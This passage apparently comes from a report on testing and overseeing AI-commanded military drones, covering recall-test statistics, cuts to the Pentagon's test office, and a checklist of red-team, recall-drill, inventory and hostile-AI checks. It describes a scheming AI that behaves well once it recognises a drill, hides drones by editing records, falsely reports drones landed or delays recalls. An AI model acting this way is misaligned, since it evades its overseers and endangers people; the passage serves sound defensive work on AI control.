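Running 3,000 recall tests is practical because the drones can fly again afterwards. Ten teams that each ran ten tests a day would finish in a month. But the results would not rule out a fault that made every drone ignore a recall at the same time. To test for that, the owner has to recall large groups together, and each group drill counts as only one trial. Even 59 drills without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence only that such a failure happens less than 5 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). At one drill a month, that would take almost five years.

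The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Colijn and Podar warn that a model becomes less accurate as conditions diverge from its training data, for example when soldiers change their uniforms. Three thousand recalls on a quiet desert range are weak evidence that recall would work in a city full of radio noise.

This problem is much worse with an adversary, who can choose the conditions. A drone might ignore recall only after receiving one unusual sequence of messages, which would turn up by chance in one test in a million. Three thousand random tests would have a 0.3 percent chance of finding the fault, but an AI that knew the sequence could use it every time. The trials would correctly show that accidental failures are rare, but the owner would have no protection against a deliberate one. Finding that kind of flaw requires testers who read the code and look for the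 worst case, as the red team did in HACMS.

### The Pentagon's test office

Some of the people best placed to do or oversee such tests in the United States lost their jobs in 2025. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth ordered the office on 27 May to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support.

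Hegseth argued that the office had redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon added that the cuts would return the office to the oversight role Congress intended and give the armed services more trust, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, reports that sources attributed the decision partly to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield.

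GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle and with programmes outside their expertise. Ending one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian posts before the cuts, 106 of them filled.

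The office's cyber assessment programme, the one most relevant to a takeover, fell from ten posts to five but was back to nine by January 2026, according to GAO. The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. Some left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because officials decided they no longer needed oversight.

Lawmakers complained in a letter that the Pentagon had supplied no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They also noted that only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes were on the oversight list in February. The Pentagon wants to buy cheap drones quickly, so many could reach units without the oversight office examining them.

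Drone designs change quickly, which is a good reason to test faster, and the services have their own testers. But Hegseth's memo identifies no redundant functions, and a service that wants a weapon has a motive to pass it in testing. The savings are also small compared with the risk, at about 0.5 percent of what the Pentagon requested for autonomous warfare in a single year.

Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office removed its public reports from its website. According to POGO, a watchdog group, the Pentagon said this strengthened operational security. POGO found in mid-August that the links were gone but the files were still online. Some secrecy is justified, because a list of unfixed flaws would help an attacker, but the office could still publish how many weapons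 it had tested and how many had failed.

The Pentagon now plans to judge autonomous weapons by their performance in competitions, exercises and combat rather than declare them "ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This should expose drones that miss their targets, but may not expose those that ignore a recall, because a commander in combat rarely tries to stop a successful attack.

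### A judge's checklist

Somebody who has to decide whether a stockpile is secure could ask for evidence from the following checks.

| Check | How to do it | Finding that should halt deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent red team | Testers with the source code and capable AI models attack the weapons and the network | A drone accepts a forged order, or the security team never notices the attack |
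| Unannounced recall drill | An outside official recalls drones carrying dummy warheads, while testers jam some of the links | A drone is still armed after its deadline, or nobody can say where it is |
| Inventory count | Inspectors count drones, warheads and signing devices by hand | A live warhead or a signing device is missing |
| Hostile-AI test | Testers take over everything the command AI can write, send or display | They can launch drones, exceed a release cap or block a recall |
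| Monitoring after deployment | A named official reviews logs and test results, and can suspend the weapon | No such official exists, or the official depends on the AI's own summaries |

The red team must not work for the supplier or for the officers who want the weapon. Otherwise, testers who report a serious flaw may be criticising the people who decide whether to hire them again.

A recall drill has to surprise the AI as well as the soldiers. If the order for the drill passes through the command network, a scheming AI will know it is a test and behave well. The official running the drill should carry the order on paper and start the recall from a separate station. Safety staff still need to know about the drill, so that nobody mistakes it for an attack.

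Inspectors should count in both directions. Looking for each drone listed in the records reveals missing weapons. Looking up each drone on the shelves reveals weapons that the records don't list, which an AI might have hidden by editing the database.

The hostile-AI test is the most useful of the five for the risk of misalignment. Testers replace the AI's outputs with their own and try to do as much damage as possible. They might tell operators that every drone has landed while some are still flying, or delay a recall by a few minutes at a time. A scheming AI can pass an ordinary evaluation of its behavior, but the result of this test doesn't depend on the AI's intentions, because it measures how much damage the people, locks and network around the AI would allow. An AI cleverer than the testers could still do more damage than they did.

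Not every failure should halt deployment. If one drone in 5,000 ignores a recall because of a broken antenna, the owner can repair it and keep testing. But a forged order that works once will probably work on every drone with the same software, so one success should keep them all grounded until engineers have fixed the flaw and the red team has tried again.

Someone also has to act on the findings. In the Pentagon survey of ten AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ. But the Pentagon's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its strategy were still incomplete in April 2026. The official who can halt deployment should be outside the programme and, if a failed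 test is overruled, should have to publish at least that fact.

A pass also applies only to the software version tested. If an owner releases a new version every month and wants 3,000 recall trials for each, its teams have to fly about 100 trials a day. The owner could reduce the number of trials by keeping the recall and disarming code in a small separate module that most updates don't change, and repeating the full series only when that module changes.
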